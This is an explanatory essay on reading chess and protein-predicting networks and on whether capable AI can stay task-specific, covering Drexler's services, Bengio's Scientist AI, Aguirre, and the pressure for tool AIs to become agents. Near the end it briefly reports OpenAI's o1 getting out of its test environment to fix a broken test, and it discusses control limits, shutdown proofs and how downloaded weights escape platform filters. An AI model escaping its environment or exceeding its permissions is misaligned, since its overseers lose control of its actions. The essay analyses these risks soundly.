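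Suppose White moves, Black replies and White moves again. The square where this third move lands often matters to the choice of first move only if the player is planning ahead. Jenner and colleagues found that patching this square in the tenth layer reduced the *log odds* of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

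They also found a part of the network that passes information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and setting a single one in that part to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

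This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult puzzles with one best line. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the full algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network considers several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior depends heavily on the position.

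Finding the look-ahead isn't enough to predict the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right answer and the last layer a wrong one. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but the final layers favoured safer play. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

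Sandmann and colleagues tested whether caution was the cause by shifting the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

Sandmann and colleagues measured safety using Stockfish 8's hand-written terms, which McGrath and colleagues had also used for their probes. Stockfish no longer uses these terms, but they are still useful for describing the networks that replaced them.

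### Chemistry and distances in ESMFold

Patching also works on protein predictors. In *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used it to find out at what stage ESMFold determines a protein's shape. They took activations from a protein containing a hairpin (two strands side by side, joined by a tight turn) and put them into a protein that had two helices (spirals) in the same place. If the prediction then contained a hairpin, the copied activations had determined that shape.

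ESMFold's 48 folding blocks update two sets of activations, one for single amino acids and one for pairs. Copying the single-amino-acid activations worked best at the first block, where it succeeded about 40% of the time, and rarely worked after the first eight. Copying the pair activations only began to work around block 25, and its success rate reached about 20% by block 35. These rates cover only the proteins in which copying both sets at every block had produced a hairpin. In a later version of the paper, *Two Stages of Folding* (2026), copying both sets at every block succeeded in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts, which covered both hairpins and helices.

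The early blocks pass on chemical information, including electric charge. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations of negatively charged amino acids from those of positively charged ones to get a "charge direction". Adding this direction to one helix and subtracting it from the other turned some of the helices into hairpins, as attraction between opposite charges might. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å farther apart.

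In the late blocks, the pair activations work much like a table of distances between amino acids. A linear probe recovered these distances with an r² of about 0.9. When researchers shifted the activations towards a distance of 5.5 Å between facing amino acids, hairpins formed. Scaling up all the pair activations expanded the whole protein.

Lu and colleagues found the same two stages in OpenFold and Boltz-1. They also translated pair activations from those programs and inserted them into ESMFold. The success rates were about 15% for OpenFold and 10% for Boltz-1, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own activations. They take this as evidence that different designs arrive at a common solution. But all three programs have a pair table, and both ESMFold and OpenFold were trained partly on AlphaFold's predictions, so some of the similarity may come from AlphaFold.

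These experiments change the activations directly, so they are stronger evidence than probes alone. They show that charge can alter a predicted shape, but not that it usually determines the shape. Boltz-1 responded to charge in these tests, yet the model still left ATP in its binding site after researchers had removed the amino acids that hold the molecule there. The activation experiments also cover only short stretches of protein, and ESMFold had low confidence in the altered structures.

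### Features extracted from ESMC

A probe starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* starts with the activations and breaks them into parts that people can then try to name. It is a small extra network that computes

features = the k largest entries of (Wx + b), with the rest set to zero,

and then tries to reconstruct the activations x from those few features. Because only a few can be active at once, each tends to stand for something more specific than a single activation does.

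The autoencoder released with ESMC turns the 2,560 activations for each amino acid into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). It uses activations from layer 60 of the 80-layer model. The choice of layer affects which features an autoencoder finds. The review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that in a similar study of ESM-2, features specific to protein families were most common in the early and middle layers.

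*RumiFold* (2026), a paper about a language model trained to fold proteins, trained its own autoencoder on ESMC's activations and compared the features with thousands of annotations in a protein database. Only 21.3% of the features matched an annotation well enough to get a label, and most of those detected a particular protein family or domain. This fits the earlier finding that ESM-2 stores patterns from protein families, but such features are also the easiest to label because databases describe families thoroughly.

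Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, applied the method to ESMFold's folding blocks. They used a language model to label 8,567 features, and 91% of those from the pair table described geometry. They also tested what the folding blocks add to their input, which comes from ESM-2. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a true case above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For pairs of amino acids that touch, adding the folding blocks' features raised the score from 0.636 to 0.954. For an enzyme's active sites, the score rose only from 0.978 to 0.984, so ESM-2 already contained nearly all of that information.

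Known biochemistry supported about 73% of the links that Liu and colleagues traced between features. This figure is weaker evidence than their causal test, because a plausible explanation is easy to find after the fact. In that test, switching off a feature changed the features linked to it 1.42 times as much as a comparable disturbance did, which is a real but modest effect.

Protein language models can also help predict the effects of mutations. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that used the probabilities and internal activations of ESM-2 and similar models for this. Such predictions show that a model contains information about which changes a protein tolerates. Researchers can make them without identifying the features responsible, so accurate predictions aren't evidence that people understand the model.

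### Goals and models of the outside world

Everything these studies found in the networks concerns chess or proteins, partly because the researchers looked for chess and protein concepts. Nearly four-fifths of ESMC's features in the *RumiFold* test have no label, so the findings don't establish that the networks represent only domain knowledge. The training data give a better reason to expect this. AlphaZero's chess network receives board positions and ESMC receives amino acid sequences. Neither input describes people, computers or the program's own situation, so a network could hardly learn about them. Biohub calls its release a "world model", meaning a model of protein biology.

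AlphaZero lacks some knowledge of the world that human players use. People set traps for opponents who are likely to make mistakes, and simplify winning positions to save time and energy. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned only from games against itself and got no reward for winning quickly. It looks for the best move against an equally strong opponent and sometimes wins very slowly.

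The look-ahead in Leela's network is the closest thing to a goal that these studies found. Jenner and colleagues connect it to an AI safety concern called *learned optimization*, in which a trained network searches internally for good outcomes, possibly by a standard its designers did not choose. The network's caution is a mild example of a learned preference that conflicts with the training goal. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles that the last layer got wrong, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. But the preference is still about chess, and none of these studies found a goal concerning anything outside the game.

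### How much readability has come back

Deep Blue's builders could inspect and change every part of its hand-written evaluation, which nobody can yet usefully do with a trained network. Hand-written evaluation was still never perfectly clear. Many of Deep Blue's features affected one another, and its builders set some of the weights too low.

| Task | Hand-written evaluation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
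| List everything that affects the score | Read the code | Not possible so far |
| Check whether a concept is present | Look it up | Fit a probe, which can mislead |
| Check whether the program uses it | Follow the calculation | Patch or shift activations |
| Change how much it matters | Edit a weight | Shift activations, with side effects |

No single percentage measures how much of these networks researchers understand. The r² of 0.75 in AlphaZero measures only how much of Stockfish's score they can recover from the network. Autoencoders reproduce 86–90% of the variation in ESMFold's single-amino-acid activations, but the missing part could still matter to the prediction. Researchers can answer many specific questions about these networks, but they can't yet fully explain how one reaches its output.

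Some of the progress in reading these networks depended on structure that their designers had kept. Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for a future move. ESMFold's pair table was likewise an obvious place for Lu and colleagues to look for distances. SimpleFold has no pair table, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether it folds proteins in the same two stages as ESMFold.

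## Whether capable systems can be kept task-specific

Nobody can yet fully explain how a trained network reaches its output, so some researchers would rather limit what AI systems can do than depend on being able to interpret them. Chess programs and protein predictors suggest that this is possible, since they do one valuable job better than any person and can do almost nothing else. But many people take the bitter lesson to mean that such systems can't last.

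### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made a detailed case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) for building advanced AI out of task-focused parts. He expected a growing collection of *services*. One system might translate documents, another might design spacecraft, and others would coordinate the rest. He was arguing against a common picture of the future in which a single AI agent improves itself until it far surpasses people and pursues its own goals.

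Drexler argues that rapid progress doesn't require an agent that improves itself, because AI research also consists of tasks. Developers can automate those tasks one at a time, until AI services do most of the work of building and testing new services. The finished products, such as a translation system, don't need the ability to develop AI. If a translation system stays the same after release, its developers can test it thoroughly beforehand.

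A task-focused system, in Drexler's sense, is limited in what it works on and for how long, but not necessarily in what it knows. Knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry makes for better translations, and a superhuman translator might know more about them than anyone. But each job begins with one text and ends with another, so a system trained to translate well and efficiently gains nothing from making plans about the world.

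Developers can enforce task-specific limits even if they can't interpret the network's internal workings. They can control what information it receives, erase its memory between jobs, keep the model small and train it only for its own task. They can also have some systems propose plans and others look for faults in those plans.

Together, the services could do anything that a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) could. Drexler sees little reason to combine all those abilities in one agent, because customers pay for results such as a design or a proof. But he also sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents. Services that can develop AI could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

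### Calls for narrow or non-agentic AI

More recent proposals limit other things. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting *agency*, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Its "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that generates theories that could explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research. It could also estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

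Bengio and colleagues list narrow knowledge as one way to make agents safer, along with restricting their actions and limiting how far ahead they plan. Their proposed Scientist AI would not be narrow, because it would need to understand people and other agents well enough to predict their behavior.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a more political proposal in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised in March 2025). He calls on society to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, defining AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives AlphaGo as an example, since it is capable but narrow and easy to control. He thinks systems with two of the properties need more care.

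Aguirre argues that people can get nearly everything they want from AI without combining all three. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who can achieve more with better tools. He accepts that some cures would arrive later, but thinks the delay would be worth it.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) favour specialised AI because they expect it to work better, not because they expect it to be safer. They argue that even people aren't general, and give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want AI that can quickly learn to beat people at any important task. That goal fits poorly with Aguirre's, because even if each finished product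 were narrow, its developers would own a learning system that they could apply to almost any task.

### The step from methods to systems

Critics of narrow AI can build an argument on Sutton's thesis:

1. General methods that use enough computing beat built-in knowledge.
2. So one general system will beat many task-specific systems.
3. So developers will build the general system.

AlphaZero used one general method to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, so the success of general methods doesn't show that capable systems must be general too. That conclusion also requires *transfer*, meaning that training one system on many tasks makes it better or cheaper at each task than a system trained on that task alone.

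*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, shows how much depends on transfer. The post faults Drexler for overlooking *foundation models*, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Suppose it costs S to train a system from scratch for one task, G to train a foundation model, and A to adapt that model to one task. For n tasks, the two approaches cost

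separate systems: n × S

one adapted model: G + n × A.

A separate system costs S for each task, while a foundation model costs G to build and A to adapt to each task. The foundation model is cheaper overall once the number of tasks is greater than G/(S − A). In the post's invented example, S is $1 trillion, G is $999 billion and A is $1 billion, so the two approaches cost the same for one task. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion and the adapted foundation model costs $1.009 trillion. But if learning the first task doesn't help with the others, A is as large as S, and the foundation model always costs more.

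Running costs favour specialised systems. A large general model needs more computing for each answer, so a company that translates millions of documents will want to shrink its model until it can do little besides translate. According to the post, specialised products are therefore likely to survive, but most would be derived from a few general models. Any flaw in one of those models could spread through the economy, but governments would have only a few companies to supervise.

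Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite resources favour specialists. A system that spreads its energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none left for each. This rules out a system that excels at every computable task, but a general system can be useful without doing that. For more realistic systems, they say a specialist typically gains more than a system that must also cover "additional unrelated tasks". Their argument is much weaker if the tasks are related.

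AlphaZero doesn't settle the question, because DeepMind did not report whether a network that had learned chess could learn Go faster.

The third claim also needs support, because developers might choose not to build the best system or a government might stop them, which is what Aguirre and Bengio are asking for.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a version of this argument in October 2017, the month DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Years earlier they had debated "foom", the idea that a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field and specialized components from many companies.

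Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's position. The program used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and played better as a result. One laboratory built it from a simple design, without relying on a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any program needing to improve itself. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that Go programs should not have advanced this way if progress in AI had to be slow and specific to each domain.

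Hanson replied that their dispute was about a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Simple, general software tools have long outperformed people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most useful software combines many of these tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to do the same. He had argued earlier, in *How Different AGI Software*, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances rather than a few big ones.

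Hanson made the better argument about AlphaGo Zero. The program showed how far a simple method can go in one game, but it provided little evidence about transfer to other tasks. He also proposed a fair test, which was to see how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

Language models are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than he had in 2017, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a simple, standard transformer and a great deal of computing, and they beat many specialised language programs without further training for the tasks. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, they were broad systems, so they count directly against Hanson's expectation that breadth requires complexity.

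Hanson's view fits progress within a single field better. KataGo needed less computing because of many modest improvements, and Stockfish's developers test thousands of small changes a year. DeepMind's lead in protein structure prediction didn't last long. Other groups reproduced AlphaFold 2, and ByteDance reported overtaking AlphaFold 3 within two years of its release.

### Why tools tend to become agents

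Limits on agency may be unstable for a different reason. In this debate, a *tool* gives information or advice and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner does. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools and more successful commercially.

The commercial argument is that human approval limits how much AI can speed up a job. If approval takes a share h of the job's original time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if approval takes half the time, the job can become at most twice as fast, however fast the AI is.

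People can also make a program's results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern Branwen, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

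The argument about intelligence is that choosing actions also helps a system think and learn. An agent can decide which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

AlphaZero and ESMFold2 support part of Branwen's argument. AlphaZero plays far better when its search can choose which lines to examine, and ESMFold2 predicts antibody complexes better when it can make many attempts and pick one. But these choices all happen inside the computation, and they improved the programs at their own tasks without widening their scope or letting them act on the world. Branwen also concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models learn mostly by predicting existing text, which involves no action in the world.

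So the commercial pressure matters more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that companies are building agents because their users want them. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow this work, but expects the pressure to continue.

The pressure to remove people from the process is much weaker where they account for little of the delay. If a laboratory test of a protein takes two weeks and a scientist spends an hour deciding which predictions to test, removing the scientist would save about 0.3% of the time. Protein predictors can therefore remain tools with little loss of speed, at least until laboratories become much faster.

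### Structure predictors became broader, up to a point

Structure predictors are one test of the premise about transfer, and in this field one broader system did replace several narrower ones. AlphaFold 3 beat most of the programs that specialised in one kind of molecule or interaction, and ESMFold2 covers a similar range.

Transfer between kinds of molecule is easy to explain in structure prediction. Proteins, DNA, RNA and drugs all consist of atoms that follow the same physics, many measured structures contain several kinds of molecule, and the prediction is always a list of atomic positions.

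AlphaFold 3 can't answer a question in English, and DeepMind had no obvious reason to train it to, because English text contains few atomic coordinates and predicting structures doesn't require writing sentences. Adapting a structure predictor to write English would probably cost about as much as training a new model.

Tu's tests of Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, suggest that broad training can include a good deal of biology. But in Zheng's test, general agents still predicted the structures of unfamiliar proteins far less accurately than AlphaFold 3.

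### Mathematics went to general models

In mathematics, general systems have outperformed specialised ones. In July 2024, DeepMind announced that two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof, which learned by a method based on AlphaZero's, searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and trained on the successful proofs. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

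A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general reasoning model. The problems differed from those of 2024, so the seven-point gain means little on its own. The more important changes are that nobody had to translate the problems and that the models finished in time.

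Specialised and general systems overlap more than they seem to. AlphaProof was built around a language model, and Google gave Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, along with a collection of good solutions and some hints for olympiad problems. Some companies still train models specifically for formal proofs. But general reasoning models now lead, rather than successors to AlphaGeometry.

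Mathematics probably suits general models because so much of it is written in words. A model trained on textbooks, papers and computer code has learned the definitions, many standard tricks and a good deal about how to organise a long argument. A protein's shape, however, depends on facts that people rarely write down in sentences. So how well a general model works in a field seems to depend on how much of the field's useful knowledge is in its training data.

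Proof checkers such as Lean are still used. Lean works by fixed rules that people wrote, and a general model can use it to check its own proofs.

### General agents that use specialised tools

General models can use protein predictors in much the same way. In a 2024 project led from Stanford University, a team of language-model agents designed nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) to bind new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents chose a protein language model from the ESM family, AlphaFold-Multimer and the older modelling program Rosetta, and combined them into a procedure for improving known nanobodies, rather than working out the folds themselves. A human researcher gave occasional guidance. Laboratory tests of 92 designs found two that bound recent variants better than the original nanobodies did.

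There is little reason to train an agent to predict protein structures itself if it can run ESMFold2. Matching the program would take a lot of training, and the agent can already use it in seconds. General and specialised systems can therefore both remain in use, a possibility that critics and defenders of narrow AI usually overlook.

Drexler thinks this kind of arrangement confirms his forecast. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he writes that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role, because one model directs others. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his ideas, adds that today's "agentic" workflows mostly organise bounded tasks and don't produce systems that pursue their own goals.

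By contrast, a comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that GPT-4 was already far more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected, since one model did the work of many separate services. That is a fair criticism of the 2019 report, which described language translation, for instance, as a job for a dedicated system.

What a combined system can do matters more for safety than how many models it contains. Aguirre would allow composite systems made of narrow parts, as long as people can monitor how the parts work together. The Stanford system is different because one of its parts, the language model, is already general. AlphaFold-Multimer stayed narrow, but that did not limit the agents, which could plan, write code and choose other tools.

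### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Some other members had also left, and the rest had moved to other projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs. Dissolving the team does not necessarily mean that DeepMind had given up on specialised systems.

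The timing makes that less convincing. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so the news reports did not mark a sudden change. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server remain available. CASP co-founder John Moult was not surprised by the break-up, because DeepMind had picked protein structure as a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. Moult says that, from the company's point of view, it had done what it set out to do and the question was what to do next.

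The break-up shows that DeepMind no longer considers structure prediction worth a dedicated team, but it is poor evidence that general models have made such teams unnecessary. Isomorphic Labs took in some of the researchers and is still developing specialised systems for drug design, as are Biohub and ByteDance.

### What keeps each system within its task

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and ESMFold2 all stay task-specific, but for different reasons. The table compares them with an agent based on a language model.

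| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero's chess network | ESMFold2 | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Custom chess chips | General chips for neural networks | General chips for neural networks | General chips for neural networks |
| **Inputs and outputs** | Chess positions in, moves out | Chess positions in, moves and scores out | Molecules in, atomic positions and confidence scores out | Text and often images in; text out, including commands that other software runs |
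| **Training data** | Little, since people set most of the weights | Its own games of chess | Protein sequences, and measured and predicted structures | Huge collections of text and code |
| **Objective** | The best score under hand-written rules | Winning the game | Matching known structures | Predicting text, then completing many kinds of task |
| **Permissions** | None, since a person moved the pieces | None beyond legal moves | None needed to make a prediction | Whatever files, accounts and tools its operators allow |

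Deep Blue was the hardest system to adapt to another task. Its builders couldn't add a new chess feature to a finished chip, let alone another game. General methods removed that barrier. The chips that trained AlphaZero for chess could train it for Go once someone supplied the rules and a new encoding. But this produced a second narrow system and left the chess network as narrow as before. A general method makes it easier to build narrow systems for new tasks, which could even help a policy of keeping systems narrow.

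AlphaZero's chess network and ESMFold2 have limits that don't depend on the systems behaving well. Whatever it has learned, the chess network can only score positions and rate moves. Its training games contained nothing about people or computers.

A language-model agent stays task-specific mainly because of its permissions. Its training data cover much of what people have written, and it can act through any program that accepts commands. An operator can restrict it to a few harmless tools and later give it access to a bank account without retraining it. Permissions can also fail. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

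Aguirre wants a stricter standard, which would require the developers of an autonomous system to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and to justify that number. They could meet this standard fairly easily for the chess network, because a short program can check that every output is a legal move. For a general agent, he hopes for mathematical proofs about the software around it, such as a proof that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but an AI agent's software is far longer.

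Some future systems will fall between ESMFold2 and the agent. Calpha predicts protein structures, but its developers adapted it from a general language model. Training a model for one task doesn't necessarily erase what it learned before, so a product like Calpha may look narrow but keep broader abilities. If the cost argument for foundation models is right, more task-specific products will be made this way, and fewer will be built with only narrow abilities.

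### Narrow systems can still do harm

A system that can only ever do one task may still be dangerous if that task is dangerous. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is unsafe even though it has no intention of hurting anyone. Drexler warns that AI services could empower people with bad intentions, and that a service that helps one person may threaten another.

Protein structure prediction is the clearest case among the systems discussed here. Knowing a protein's structure helps a researcher design a drug that blocks it, but the same knowledge could help somebody study or alter a toxin. According to Biohub's model card for ESMFold2, a safety team at Biohub assesses its models before release. That assessment informed Biohub's decision to publish ESMFold2's code and weights. Biohub also detects and restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins on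 its own free platform.

Those restrictions apply to the platform, so they don't bind someone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The larger version of ESMFold2 had about 274,000 downloads in one month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Aguirre argues more generally that once developers release a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safety measures. He would restrict what developers may release, much as governments restrict details of explosives and nuclear technology.

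How much this matters depends on how much a predicted structure would help someone who wants to cause harm. That person would still have to make the protein, test it and find a way to use it. Biohub warns that every prediction is a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. But drug designers face similar obstacles and still find the predictions valuable. Biohub's models have produced designs that bound their targets in laboratory tests, so such models might also be useful to people with bad intentions.

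Keeping a model narrow protects mainly against the risk that it will pursue its own goals. It does much less to prevent misuse, because the user supplies the goal. A general agent could increase the risk of misuse by choosing the right specialised programs and running them for someone who lacks the training to do so. Biohub's filter can check an agent's requests as it does a person's, but only if the agent uses Biohub's platform.
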